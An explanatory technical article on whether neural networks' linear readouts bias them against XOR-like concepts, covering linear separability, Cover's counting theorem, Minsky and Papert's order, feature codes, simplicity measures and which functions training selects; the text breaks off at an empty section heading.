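# Do linear readouts disfavour XOR-like concepts? The evidence on neural networks' bias toward simple functions

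## What the question asks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The last step is usually a weighted sum. For example, the network classifies an image as a dog if a weighted sum of the final layer's activity passes a threshold. According to one hypothesis, this design favours concepts that depend on a single property of the input ("all pink objects") over those that depend on a combination of properties ("pink elephants"). Two properties give four kinds of object, and the table shows which of four concepts apply to each kind.

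| | Elephant | Not an elephant |
|---|---|---|
| **Pink** | "pink", AND, OR | "pink", OR, XOR |
| **Grey** | OR, XOR | none of the four |

"Pink elephant" is an AND concept (a conjunction), which holds only when something is both pink and an elephant. "Pink or an elephant" is an OR concept, and "pink or an elephant but not both" is an XOR ("exclusive or") concept.

A weighted sum can easily pick out pink elephants, although "pink elephant" is the usual example of a concept that should give such a network trouble. If an object gets one point for being pink and one for being an elephant, and the threshold is 1.5, only pink elephants pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives OR, and then setting the elephant weight to zero gives "pink". No choice of weights gives XOR, which accepts only objects with exactly one of the two properties. If pinkness alone lifts an object over the threshold, and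 so does elephanthood alone, then both weights are positive and a pink elephant scores higher still, but XOR requires it to fail. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains this geometrically. If the four kinds of object are the corners of a square, the two that XOR accepts are diagonally opposite, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. A concept is linearly separable when a straight line, or its counterpart in more dimensions, divides members from non-members without error.

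The hypothesis has a strong form, about XOR, and a weak form, about AND. A weighted sum of "pink" and "elephant" cannot express XOR. It can express AND, but AND might still be harder to learn than "pink", for instance because its boundary has to pass closer to the nearest examples.

### Features, codes and readouts

A feature is a property of the input that a network's internal activity encodes, such as "pink". Researchers have struggled to define the term exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They leaned toward the last but warned against settling on a definition too early. The choice matters for XOR because, if any function of the input counts, "pink or an elephant but not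 both" is as much a feature as "pink", and a network whose activity encoded it directly would need only one weight to output it.

A linear readout is the weighted sum itself:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Here a₁ to a_d are the activities of the d units in a layer, the w's are weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no answer, the network compares the score with a threshold. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the output of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Any computation more complicated than a weighted sum has to happen in earlier layers.

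The concepts a readout can pick out therefore depend on how those layers encode the input. *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, draws the classic distinction between local and distributed representations. A local representation gives each item its own unit. A distributed representation makes each item a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. One virtue they listed for distributed representations is automatic generalization. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the units active for "chimpanzee", its predictions about gorillas also shift, because many of the same units are active for "gorilla". If each animal had its own unit, learning about chimpanzees would not change the predictions about gorillas.

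In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe drew up several codes that a few on-off units might use to represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023) reworked them in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, and asked which sets of objects a later unit could select by taking a weighted sum of each code's units. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen kinds of object, for which the three main codes compare as follows.

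| Code | What the units stand for | Units needed | What a later unit can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | one unit per pairing of colour and shape | 16 | any set of objects |
| Compositional | one unit per colour, one per shape | 8 | any colour, any shape, any single pairing, but no XOR set |
| Dense | each object is an arbitrary on-off pattern | 4 | any single object, but not most colours, shapes or sets |

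Olah's test case is a unit that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles, which is an XOR set. Positive weights on the two wanted units and zero on the rest achieve this under the local code, but no choice of weights does under the compositional code. A black circle and a white triangle together contain black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do a black triangle and a white circle. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the members of one pair cannot both score above the threshold while the members of the other both score below it.

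The sharing that lets the compositional code generalize also rules out XOR. When a readout learns something about black circles, it also learns something about everything black and everything circular. Under the local code, the readout can treat each pairing separately, so what it learns about black circles doesn't carry over to black triangles.

Olah argues that dense codes follow a different strategy from compositional codes, although they look like a more extreme version of them. Dense codes pack in many unrelated items but make most groupings unreadable, and which groupings stay readable depends on how the codes happen to be assigned. For example, two units could encode the four objects of the first table as 00 for the pink elephant, 10 for the pink non-elephant, 11 for the grey elephant and 01 for the grey non-elephant, where each digit is one unit's state. The first digit is then 1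 for exactly the two members of XOR, so a readout gets XOR from one unit. "Elephant" becomes the hard concept because its members, 00 and 11, lie at opposite corners. Whether XOR is hard therefore depends on the code. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

Any claim that linear readouts disfavour XOR-like concepts thus assumes that networks encode properties like "pink" and "elephant" separately and in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If a layer encodes a feature as a direction in its activity, a unit in the next layer can select that feature in a single step. They also showed that small networks can store more features than they have units by using directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition. This overlap makes the features harder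 to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two properties that other researchers often treat as one. A layer represents features linearly when its activity is a sum of one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's value. The features are linearly accessible when a weighted sum of the activity recovers each value to within a small error. If at most k of m features are present at once, some decoder can recover them all from a number of units proportional to k log(m/k), but a linear decoder needs a number that grows almost as the square of k. A network could therefore encode "pink" and "elephant" as directions but have too few units for a linear readout to recover either accurately.

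### Why a bias matters when a network can represent everything

Adding a single layer of hidden units between input and readout allows a network to compute XOR. If one hidden unit computes OR and another computes AND, a readout that subtracts AND from OR gives 1 for objects in the XOR concept and 0 for all others. Larger networks can represent far more functions, and Paren (2026) observes in *Sometimes less is more* that most networks can approximate most functions. It remains an open question which function training will produce.

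The training data often leave that undecided. Suppose a network sees pink non-elephants and grey elephants labelled "yes" and grey non-elephants labelled "no", but never sees a pink elephant. OR and XOR both fit these examples perfectly and disagree only about the missing case. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner end up with one rather than the other. The room for such bias grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, and a training set that covers 1,000 of them leaves 24 open, so 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, functions fit it without error. Photographs leave similar gaps. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour works except on polar bears, and a more complicated rule based on shape works almost everywhere.

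Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization*, analysed a model that can represent XOR but is still biased against it. They began with a linear readout over separate units for each component of the input, such as a colour and a shape. Its output can only be a sum of one value per component, f₁(colour) + f₂(shape), so it cannot fit XOR even on the training data. They then placed a very wide layer with fixed random weights before the readout. This adds a third term to the output, f₁₂(colour, shape), with its own value for each pairing, so the model can fit any labels. But the third term helps only with pairings that occurred in training. For a new pairing, the model relies on f₁ + f₂ alone. Pinkness and elephants both went with "yes" in training, so the model outputs "yes" for the missing pink elephant, which agrees with OR and not with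 XOR.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims. The narrowest is that a given readout over given features cannot represent a concept, which can be proved or disproved mathematically. For example, a linear readout over the features "pink" and "elephant" can represent their AND but not their XOR.

A separate claim is that when several concepts fit the data equally well, a learner tends to end up with one that is not XOR-like. Lippl and Stachenfeld's model shows that this can happen even when the learner can represent every concept. A learner may also fail to learn a concept even when the data rule out every alternative. The standard case is parity, which extends XOR to many features and is true when an odd number of them are present. Kövér and colleagues point out that a transformer can represent parity with suitable weights, but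 that transformers fail to learn it in practice. Their explanation is that functions of this kind occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights, which random starting weights will almost certainly miss. This explanation concerns the whole transformer and gives the readout no special role.

The broadest claim is that networks favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong bias toward them in networks that classify strings of bits. Even if all networks had this bias, that would not show that linear readouts cause it. The layers below may contribute as much or more. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that trained networks may represent simple, linear features more strongly and more consistently than highly nonlinear ones. A readout fed by such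 layers would favour the simple feature even if the readout itself had no such bias.

### What counts as simple

Paren reviews several rival definitions of "simple" in this literature and finds no consensus. Four of them matter most for XOR-like concepts.

- Degree: write each feature as +1 or −1 and the concept as a polynomial in these variables; the degree is the largest number of features multiplied together in any term.
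- Sensitivity: count how many single features would change the answer if flipped, and average this count over all inputs.
- Compressed length: the number of bits in the shortest description of the function, or in the ideal case (Kolmogorov complexity) of the shortest program that computes it.
- Number of linear pieces: the smallest number of straight segments from which one can build a boundary that classifies as accurately as possible, the measure that Shah and colleagues chose.

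Three of these are easy to work out for the concepts in the first table. Compressed length means little for a function with only four possible inputs.

| Concept | Degree | Average sensitivity | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pink" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With x for pink and y for elephant, AND is (−1 + x + y + xy)/2 and XOR is −xy. Both have degree 2 because both contain the product xy, although AND also contains each feature singly. A bias toward low degree would therefore disfavour pink elephants as well as XOR, while a bias toward low sensitivity or few linear pieces would disfavour only XOR. Evidence for "simplicity bias" can thus support the weak form of the hypothesis under one measure of simplicity and have no bearing on it under another.

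*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) refines the first measure by comparing whole degree profiles, which describe how much of a function lies in terms of each degree. It looks for the function with the lowest profile among those that fit the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, extend the idea to images and text. They fit a polynomial to a network's output along the straight line between two data points, then average the degrees of the polynomial's terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients.

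Average sensitivity can also be too coarse a measure. "The first bit is 1" has an average sensitivity of 1 at any input length, while the average sensitivity of majority ("more ones than zeros") grows with the square root of the length. Yet Kövér and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely do not compute the first-bit concept on long inputs. In their experiments, transformers reliably learned majority. They attribute the difference to the number of inputs whose label stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. Majority has a great many of these, and the first-bit concept has none.

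Compressed length differs most from the other measures on parity. Parity of n features has degree n and sensitivity n, the highest possible values, but a one-line program can compute it. A preference for short descriptions would not by itself predict that parity is hard for networks. Paren expects the measures to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. That is reasonable for photographs and text, but much of the evidence about XOR comes from such functions.

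Unlike the other measures, description length takes the amount of data into account. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as minimizing the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on the training examples. The rule's description stays the same length as examples are added, but the corrections take more bits. A rule that takes 100 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example therefore has the smaller total after 1,000 examples. On this view, a network that learns "pink" from a small training set may learn a combination from a larger one.

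Some researchers avoid defining simplicity and instead distinguish a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) from its predictivity (how often it agrees with the label). Using availability to explain what networks learn risks being circular, because the evidence that a feature is available may just be that networks learn it. Paren avoids this problem by fixing availability in advance. Every feature in the experiments is a parity hidden in a string of bits, and a longer string makes the feature less available.

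## What a linear readout can and cannot represent

Four inequalities are enough to prove that no weighted sum of two features gives XOR. Let x₁ be 1 for pink objects and 0 for others, let x₂ be 1 for elephants and 0 for others, and let the readout answer "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To compute XOR, the weights must satisfy all of these:

- pink non-elephant, "yes": w₁ + b > 0
- grey elephant, "yes": w₂ + b > 0
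- pink elephant, "no": w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0
- grey non-elephant, "no": b ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both hold, so no such weights exist. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, set out the same conditions for XOR's complement, "both or neither".

The proof also holds for layers with more than two units. Suppose a layer of a thousand units encodes pinkness by adding one pattern of activity and elephanthood by adding another. For any weighted sum of the activities, the scores of the two members of XOR still add up to the same total as the scores of the two non-members. A distributed representation therefore does not help as long as the two features simply add.

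Minsky and Papert preferred a second proof because it extends to more features. XOR treats its two features alike, so if the weights w₁ and w₂ worked, they would also work when swapped. Their average w, applied to both features, would then work too, giving a score of wm + b, where m is the number of features present. This score would have to be at most zero at m = 0, above zero at m = 1 and at most zero at m = 2, but a straight line cannot rise and then fall. For parity of n features, the same averaging leaves a polynomial in m whose sign must change at every step from m = 0 to m = n, so its degree must be at least n.

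They defined the order of a concept as the smallest k for which a readout can compute the concept from yes-or-no functions that each depend on at most k features. Single features, ANDs and ORs have order 1, XOR has order 2 and parity of n features has order n. A readout can thus compute parity only if at least one of the functions it reads depends on all n features. Order can differ from degree because the readout applies a threshold. AND has degree 2 but order 1, since a readout can compute it by thresholding the sum of the two features.

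AND is easy for a linear readout only when its parts are features. Minsky and Papert gave an example with three groups of input points, A, B and C. "More of A than of C is present" and "more of B than of C is present" both have order 1, but the order of their AND grows without limit as the groups grow. If "pink" and "elephant" were each a weighted vote over many lower-level features, a linear readout of those features might be unable to compute "pink elephant", even if it also received many combinations of a few features each.

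### How many concepts a readout can compute

Each of the four kinds of object can be in or out of a concept, so two features allow 16 possible concepts. *What Perceptrons Can Compute*, a chapter of university course notes, lists all 16 and marks 14 as linearly separable. The exceptions are XOR and its complement. Counts in *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), show that the linearly separable share falls quickly with more features.

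| Features | Possible concepts | Linearly separable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |

The number 14 follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take p points in N dimensions, placed so that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of ways to divide them with a flat boundary through the origin is

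C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula for C(p, N) by adding one point at a time. Each division of the old points remains possible, and it becomes two if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through the new point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) divisions double. This gives C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step yields the formula. The readout's constant b counts as one extra dimension, so four objects and two features mean p = 4 and N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The theorem is usually named after Cover, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credited several earlier authors and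 traced their proofs to the mathematician Schläfli.

By the theorem, any code that places the four objects in a plane, with no three on a line, allows 14 groupings and excludes two. Rearranging the objects can change which two are excluded, but it cannot make all 16 groupings readable. The square excludes XOR and its complement. The two-unit dense code in the previous section, which made XOR readable, excludes "elephant" and "not an elephant" instead. Placing the pink elephant inside the triangle formed by the other three objects would exclude AND and its complement.

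With three or more features, Cover's formula gives only an upper limit on the number of separable concepts, because the corners of a cube are not in general position (four of them lie on each face). For three features, the limit is 128 and the true count is 104. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) proved that the count approaches 2 × (2ⁿ−1 choose n) as the number of features, n, grows. When n is large, specifying one separable concept therefore takes about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, while specifying an arbitrary concept takes 2ⁿ bits. For 100 features, a separable concept takes about 9,500 bits and an arbitrary one takes more than 10³⁰.

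These shares are a poor guide to how often a readout will fail on concepts people care about, because nearly all of the excluded functions follow no pattern that anyone would name. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, objected that theories of this kind can do little more than count, and that they leave out the individual patterns. Some excluded concepts are quite ordinary, though, and do not look like XOR. A linear readout over "pink", "striped", "elephant" and "tiger" cannot pick out "a pink elephant or a striped tiger", for the same reason that a linear readout cannot pick out Olah's black circles and white triangles.

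### Grading the concepts

A linear readout can compute some concepts with more room for error than others. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, the four objects are the corners of a square with sides of length 2. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For "pink", the best boundary runs midway between two opposite sides, and the margin is 1. For "pink elephant", the best boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cuts off one corner. The margin is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is the distance from the line to that corner and to the two neighbouring ones.

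For an AND of k features, the sum x₁ + … + x_k equals k for members and at most k − 2 for non-members. A boundary at k − 1 has a margin of 1/√k. This is the largest margin a linear boundary can have, because the average of the k nearest non-members is only 2/√k from the member. XOR has no margin because no linear boundary separates its members from its non-members.

Least squares gives another grading. Let the readout predict 1 for members and 0 for non-members with the smallest average squared error, and ask what share of the variance in the labels it explains. Written as a polynomial in the two features,

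AND = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4

If the four kinds of object are equally common, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ each have mean zero and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with one another. Each therefore contributes the square of its coefficient, (1/4)² = 1/16, to the variance of AND, which is 3/16 in total. The single features x₁ and x₂ together account for two thirds of that variance. The remaining third comes from the product x₁x₂, which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can approximate. Single features explain all the variance of "pink", which is (1 + x₁)/2, and none of the variance of XOR, which is (1 − x₁x₂)/2.

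An AND of k features expands in the same way into a constant and 2ᵏ − 1 other terms with equal coefficients. Only k of these terms are single features, so a linear readout explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance.

| Concept | Best margin | Variance that single features explain | Best accuracy of a readout with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pink" | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| AND of two features | 0.71 | 67% | 100% |
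| AND of three features | 0.58 | 43% | 100% |
| AND of ten features | 0.32 | 1% | 100% |
| XOR | none | 0% | 75% |

The two gradings differ most clearly on long conjunctions. An AND of ten features keeps about a third of the margin of a single feature, but a least-squares readout explains almost none of its variance. The fitted score is 11/1,024 for the concept's one member and 9/1,024 for the nearest non-members. A threshold placed in that tiny gap would still classify every object correctly. The mathematics therefore gives some support to the weak form of the hypothesis, that AND is harder than "pink". How much harder depends on whether training rewards a wide margin or a small squared error, and on which function training selects.

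The last column shows that a linear readout can still match XOR on three of the four kinds of object. OR, for example, is wrong only about pink elephants. Because the readout can match XOR on any three kinds, its lowest possible error rate is the frequency of the rarest kind. Suppose that one object in a hundred is a pink elephant and the other three kinds are equally common. Treating XOR as OR then causes errors on only 1% of objects, and single features explain about 84% of the variance of XOR. The figures of 75% and 0% hold only for balanced data, which researchers often construct for experiments, but real collections of objects are seldom balanced.

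### Adding a coordinate

A linear readout can separate XOR if it receives one more suitable input, the simplest being the product x₁x₂. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Linear separability and feature design*, show this with features coded as 0 and 1. The product is then AND, and the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 for the two members of XOR and 0 for the other two objects. A network with a unit for "pink elephant" can therefore output "pink or an elephant but not both" with three weights.

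With features coded as +1 and −1, the extra coordinate places the four objects at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far apart. XOR then has a margin of 1, the same as "pink", and AND has a margin of 2/√3, or about 1.15. The order of difficulty from the square no longer holds, though how much it changes depends on how strongly the layer encodes the product. If the third coordinate is only a tenth as large as the other two, the margin for XOR is 0.1.

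Many other functions of the two features work as well as the product. A function h is suitable if

h(pink elephant) + h(grey non-elephant) ≠ h(pink non-elephant) + h(grey elephant)

When the two sides are equal, h is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant on these four objects, even if its formula looks non-linear. When they differ, h also includes a nonzero multiple of x₁x₂, which the readout can isolate by subtracting the weighted sum and the constant.

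A unit with random weights usually passes this test. Take a rectified unit, a common type that outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If it receives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its output on the four objects equals a constant plus

(w₁/2)x₁ + (w₂/2)x₂ ± (m/2)x₁x₂

where m is the smaller of the two weights in absolute value. Whenever both weights differ from zero, the product is present, so this one unit together with the original features makes XOR separable. But the product's coefficient is never larger than that of either single feature. The random unit lets the readout compute XOR and still encodes "pink" and "elephant" at least as strongly.

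Fleuret reports a test in which a linear classifier had to tell images of handwritten eights from other digits. Adding products of randomly chosen pairs of pixels to the 784 original pixels lowered the classifier's error on both training and test images. Extra coordinates let the readout fit more functions, including wrong ones. As the number of products grew, the gap between training and test error widened, which is a sign of overfitting.

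### The price in dimensions

One product is enough to represent one known XOR. To represent any XOR of two features among n, a layer needs a coordinate for every pair, which means 4,950 products for 100 features. Parities of three features would need another 161,700. To make every possible concept separable, the layer needs 2ⁿ dimensions, counting the constant, which is as many as a local code with one unit per combination. Separating half of all concepts would still take about 2ⁿ⁻¹ weights, even with the 2ⁿ combinations in general position, because Cover found that a linear readout can separate about two randomly labelled patterns per adjustable weight. That is 512 weights for ten features and 524,288 for twenty.

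Minsky and Papert made this problem central to their case. They defined a perceptron as a readout over a fixed set of simpler yes-or-no functions, which could in principle compute everything, but only if that set were "astronomically large". Parity was their main example. If the inputs to the readout are ANDs of features, it needs an AND for every subset of the n features, and a reliable readout also needs weights that at least double with each added feature. They calculated that storing the weights would take more memory than storing a list of all the patterns the readout was supposed to recognize. Yet the same parity needs only one coordinate if the features are coded as +1 and −1 and the layer supplies the product of all n. The difficulty comes from fixing the inputs before knowing which concept the readout will have to compute.

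On balanced data, the 2ⁿ parities over subsets of n features are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions. As *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) notes, the best approximation a readout can make from fixed inputs is a projection onto the space those inputs span. With N inputs, that space has at most N dimensions, so the shares of variance it captures, summed over all parities, cannot exceed N. The average share is therefore at most N/2ⁿ. With 20 features and 10,000 inputs, the readout explains on average less than 1% of a parity's variance, however large its weights are.

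Later work turned such arguments into formal comparisons with trained networks. For a family of parity problems, Daniely and Malach proved an exponential gap between networks that train their hidden units and linear models over fixed or random features (*Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, 2020). *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) shows that, for parity of k features, either the number of fixed features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with k.

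Functions other than parity can also require exponentially many fixed features. Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2019 that random features cannot approximate the output of a single rectified unit with n inputs unless their number or their weights grow exponentially with n. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro strengthened this result in *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020), showing that the number of random features must grow exponentially whatever the weights. A rectified unit is about as simple as any component of a network, so a function that fixed features handle badly is not necessarily complex or XOR-like, and their failure is only weak evidence that it is.

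The projection argument also applies equally to single features and XORs, because linear readouts of N fixed inputs can fully capture at most N uncorrelated concepts of either kind. XORs fare worse only because there are many more of them (100 single features form 4,950 pairs) and because the usual coding assigns the available dimensions to the single features.

All of these bounds assume that the inputs to the readout stay fixed. In *Perceptrons*, training means adjusting only the output unit, as *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) points out. A network that also trains its lower layers needs coordinates only for the combinations that the task calls for, and *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* shows that it can find them when the structure of the inputs gives clues about the labels. XOR is therefore hard for a linear readout only relative to the features it receives.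 Whether a trained network's lower layers supply only "pink" and "elephant" or also their XOR is an empirical question, so reports of XOR directions inside language models bear on the hypothesis.

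## Which function training selects when several fit the data

A readout over 1,000 units has far more weights than it needs to fit 100 examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights usually fit them perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) note in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that gradient descent converges to the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) if the weights start at zero and the error is the mean squared difference between score and label. This happens because each step adds multiples of the training examples' activity patterns to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of those patterns. Any other perfect fit equals this one plus a component at right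 angles to every pattern, which increases the norm without changing any training score.

A linear readout with a small weight norm relies more on features that vary strongly. Suppose the training data contain only pink elephants, labelled +1, and grey non-elephants, labelled −1. The layer encodes pinkness as an activity of +1 or −1, but elephanthood as only +0.5 or −0.5. The perfect fit with the smallest norm has weights of 0.8 for pinkness and 0.4 for elephanthood. Pinkness then contributes 0.8 of a pink elephant's score and elephanthood 0.2, in proportion to their variances. A pink non-elephant scores 0.6, so the readout classifies it as +1. If the layer encoded elephanthood as only +0.1 or −0.1, elephanthood would contribute about 1% of a pink elephant's score.

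Classifiers often train on the logistic loss instead, an error that keeps falling as scores move further to the correct side of the threshold. On linearly separable data, the weights then grow without limit, but Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the boundary converges to the one with the largest margin. Lippl and Stachenfeld treat this as another case of norm minimization, because the largest-margin boundary also has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The margin is a distance in the layer's activity, so encoding a feature more strongly widens the margin of a boundary that uses it. A readout therefore favours whichever of "pink" and XOR the layer below encodes more strongly.

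### Why random features favour low degree

A layer of random units usually encodes single features more strongly than products of features. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* turns this into a prediction about which function training selects. A function's Fourier–Walsh expansion is the polynomial that determines its degree, with features coded as +1 or −1. The coefficient of each product is the average, over all possible inputs, of the function times that product. For a majority vote among three voters, the expansion is

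Maj = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

A function's degree profile is the list of the sums of its squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. For majority, the profile is 1/4, 0, 3/4, 0. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller total at the highest degree where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest profile among all those that fit the training data, and it is always unique.

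Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on every example, and adding any multiple of it to majority leaves the fit perfect. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the product of all three votes and leaves

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

This function has degree 2 instead of 3. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, it equals 2x₃ − 1, which has the same sign as voter 3's vote. So if voter 3 votes +1, the learned rule outputs +1 even though the majority voted −1.

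The paper proves that a random features model, in which only the readout from a very wide layer of fixed random units is trained, converges to the min-degree interpolator. The proof relies on training selecting the readout with the smallest norm that fits the data. With d input features, a random unit's squared coefficient on a product of k features shrinks in proportion to 1/dᵏ. The readout needs large weights to compensate, so a term of degree k requires a squared norm of at least the order of dᵏ. With 100 input features, a product of two features requires roughly 100 times the squared norm of a single feature.

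The theorem assumes that the target depends on a few features while the total number of features grows. Its result also depends on the type of unit. Units that square their weighted sum encode products of two features as strongly as single features, so they do not favour single features. Rectified units still favour single features over products of two, but they encode products of three unusually weakly. The bias therefore comes from the readout and the random layer together, and a different layer can remove it.

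The paper also proves results for two kinds of linear network, which have several layers but no non-linear units. These proofs cover only the case where one feature keeps the same value throughout training, and they show that the network then learns a constant instead of a weight on that feature. Linear networks cannot compute XOR, so only the proof for random features is relevant to the choice between XOR and the other functions that fit the data.

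### The hidden pink elephant

The smallest example is from the opening section, where the training data cover three of XOR's four cells and omit the pink elephant. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the additive fit gives the omitted cell a score of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, well above a threshold of 0.5, so the model learns OR.

OR and XOR both have degree 2 as Boolean functions, so their degrees don't explain why training selects OR over XOR. The learned function is the sum of the two features, which has degree 1. It agrees with OR only after the threshold turns the score of 2 into a "yes".

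The same sum determines which function is selected in the other cases where pink elephants are missing from the training data. The additive score for a pink elephant is always the label for pink non-elephants plus the label for grey elephants minus the label for grey non-elephants.

| Grey non-elephant | Pink non-elephant | Grey elephant | Score for pink elephant | Concept selected | Concept passed over |
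|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | OR | XOR |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | "neither" | "both or neither" |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | "pink" | "pink but not an elephant" |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing qualifies | "pink elephant" |

The first two rows support the strong form of the hypothesis, and the last two support the weak form. In the third row, both concepts are linearly separable over the two features, but the additive fit still selects the one that depends on a single feature.

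Transformers behave similarly. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, transformers received 15 bits, and the target was the XOR of two of them. The training data excluded only the inputs with one particular combination of these two bits. Averaged over ten runs, the learned function was close to the sum of the two bits plus a constant, with a coefficient near zero on their product. Another target was a weighted sum of three pairwise products, x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀. The training inputs were restricted so that each product always equalled the remaining one of the three bits. The transformers learned approximately x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁, which replaces every XOR with a single feature.

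In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated the XOR test with five random seeds. Ordinary transformers classified every seen combination correctly and scored 0% on the hidden one. Guessing would average 50%, so a score of 0% means they consistently learned the additive rule. Accuracy on the hidden combination rose to 100% when the researchers added an adjustable bias to attention, the mechanism that controls which parts of the input exchange information, to make the two relevant positions interact. Building the same pattern into the initial attention weights left accuracy at 0%, because training erased the pattern. The transformer could therefore represent XOR, but learning it required a designer who knew which two features to pair.

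The min-degree rule has exceptions. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned a "leaky" version, a mixture of the low-degree function and the true one, and larger learning rates could increase the leak. In the hidden-cell example, if XOR's share of the mixture is α, the pink elephant scores 2(1 − α), so the label changes to "no" only when α exceeds 3/4.

Transformers sometimes departed from the low-degree solution too. In transformers with causal attention and no positional encodings, XOR made up about half of the learned function for two of eight placements of the relevant bits. The preference for low-degree solutions also weakened when the input contained few irrelevant features. When the target was the parity of four bits and one of them was held constant during training, a transformer that received only those four bits learned nearly the full parity function. With a few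 irrelevant bits added to the input, it learned the low-degree solution instead.

Pushkin and colleagues found that the rule depends on the features having only two values. In one example, the target always equals 1, x₁ is always 1 in the training inputs, and the other features each take at least three values. The min-degree solution is the constant 1, but a random features model with units of the form (1 + z)² converges to (2/5)x₁ + 3/5. Their transformers learned low-degree functions on some such tasks and higher-degree ones on others. Results about pink and grey may therefore not carry over to a feature that varies continuously, such as hue.

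Longer parities have the same problem as the hidden pink elephant. If no training example has more than r of a parity's k features present, a function of degree r fits every example. The pink elephant is the case k = 2 and r = 1. On the full set of inputs, with labels of +1 and −1, the min-degree interpolator's mean squared error exceeds (k−1 choose r)². For ten features with at most five present in training, the error exceeds 126², or 15,876, because the interpolator grows rapidly outside the region the training data cover.

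### Sums over familiar combinations

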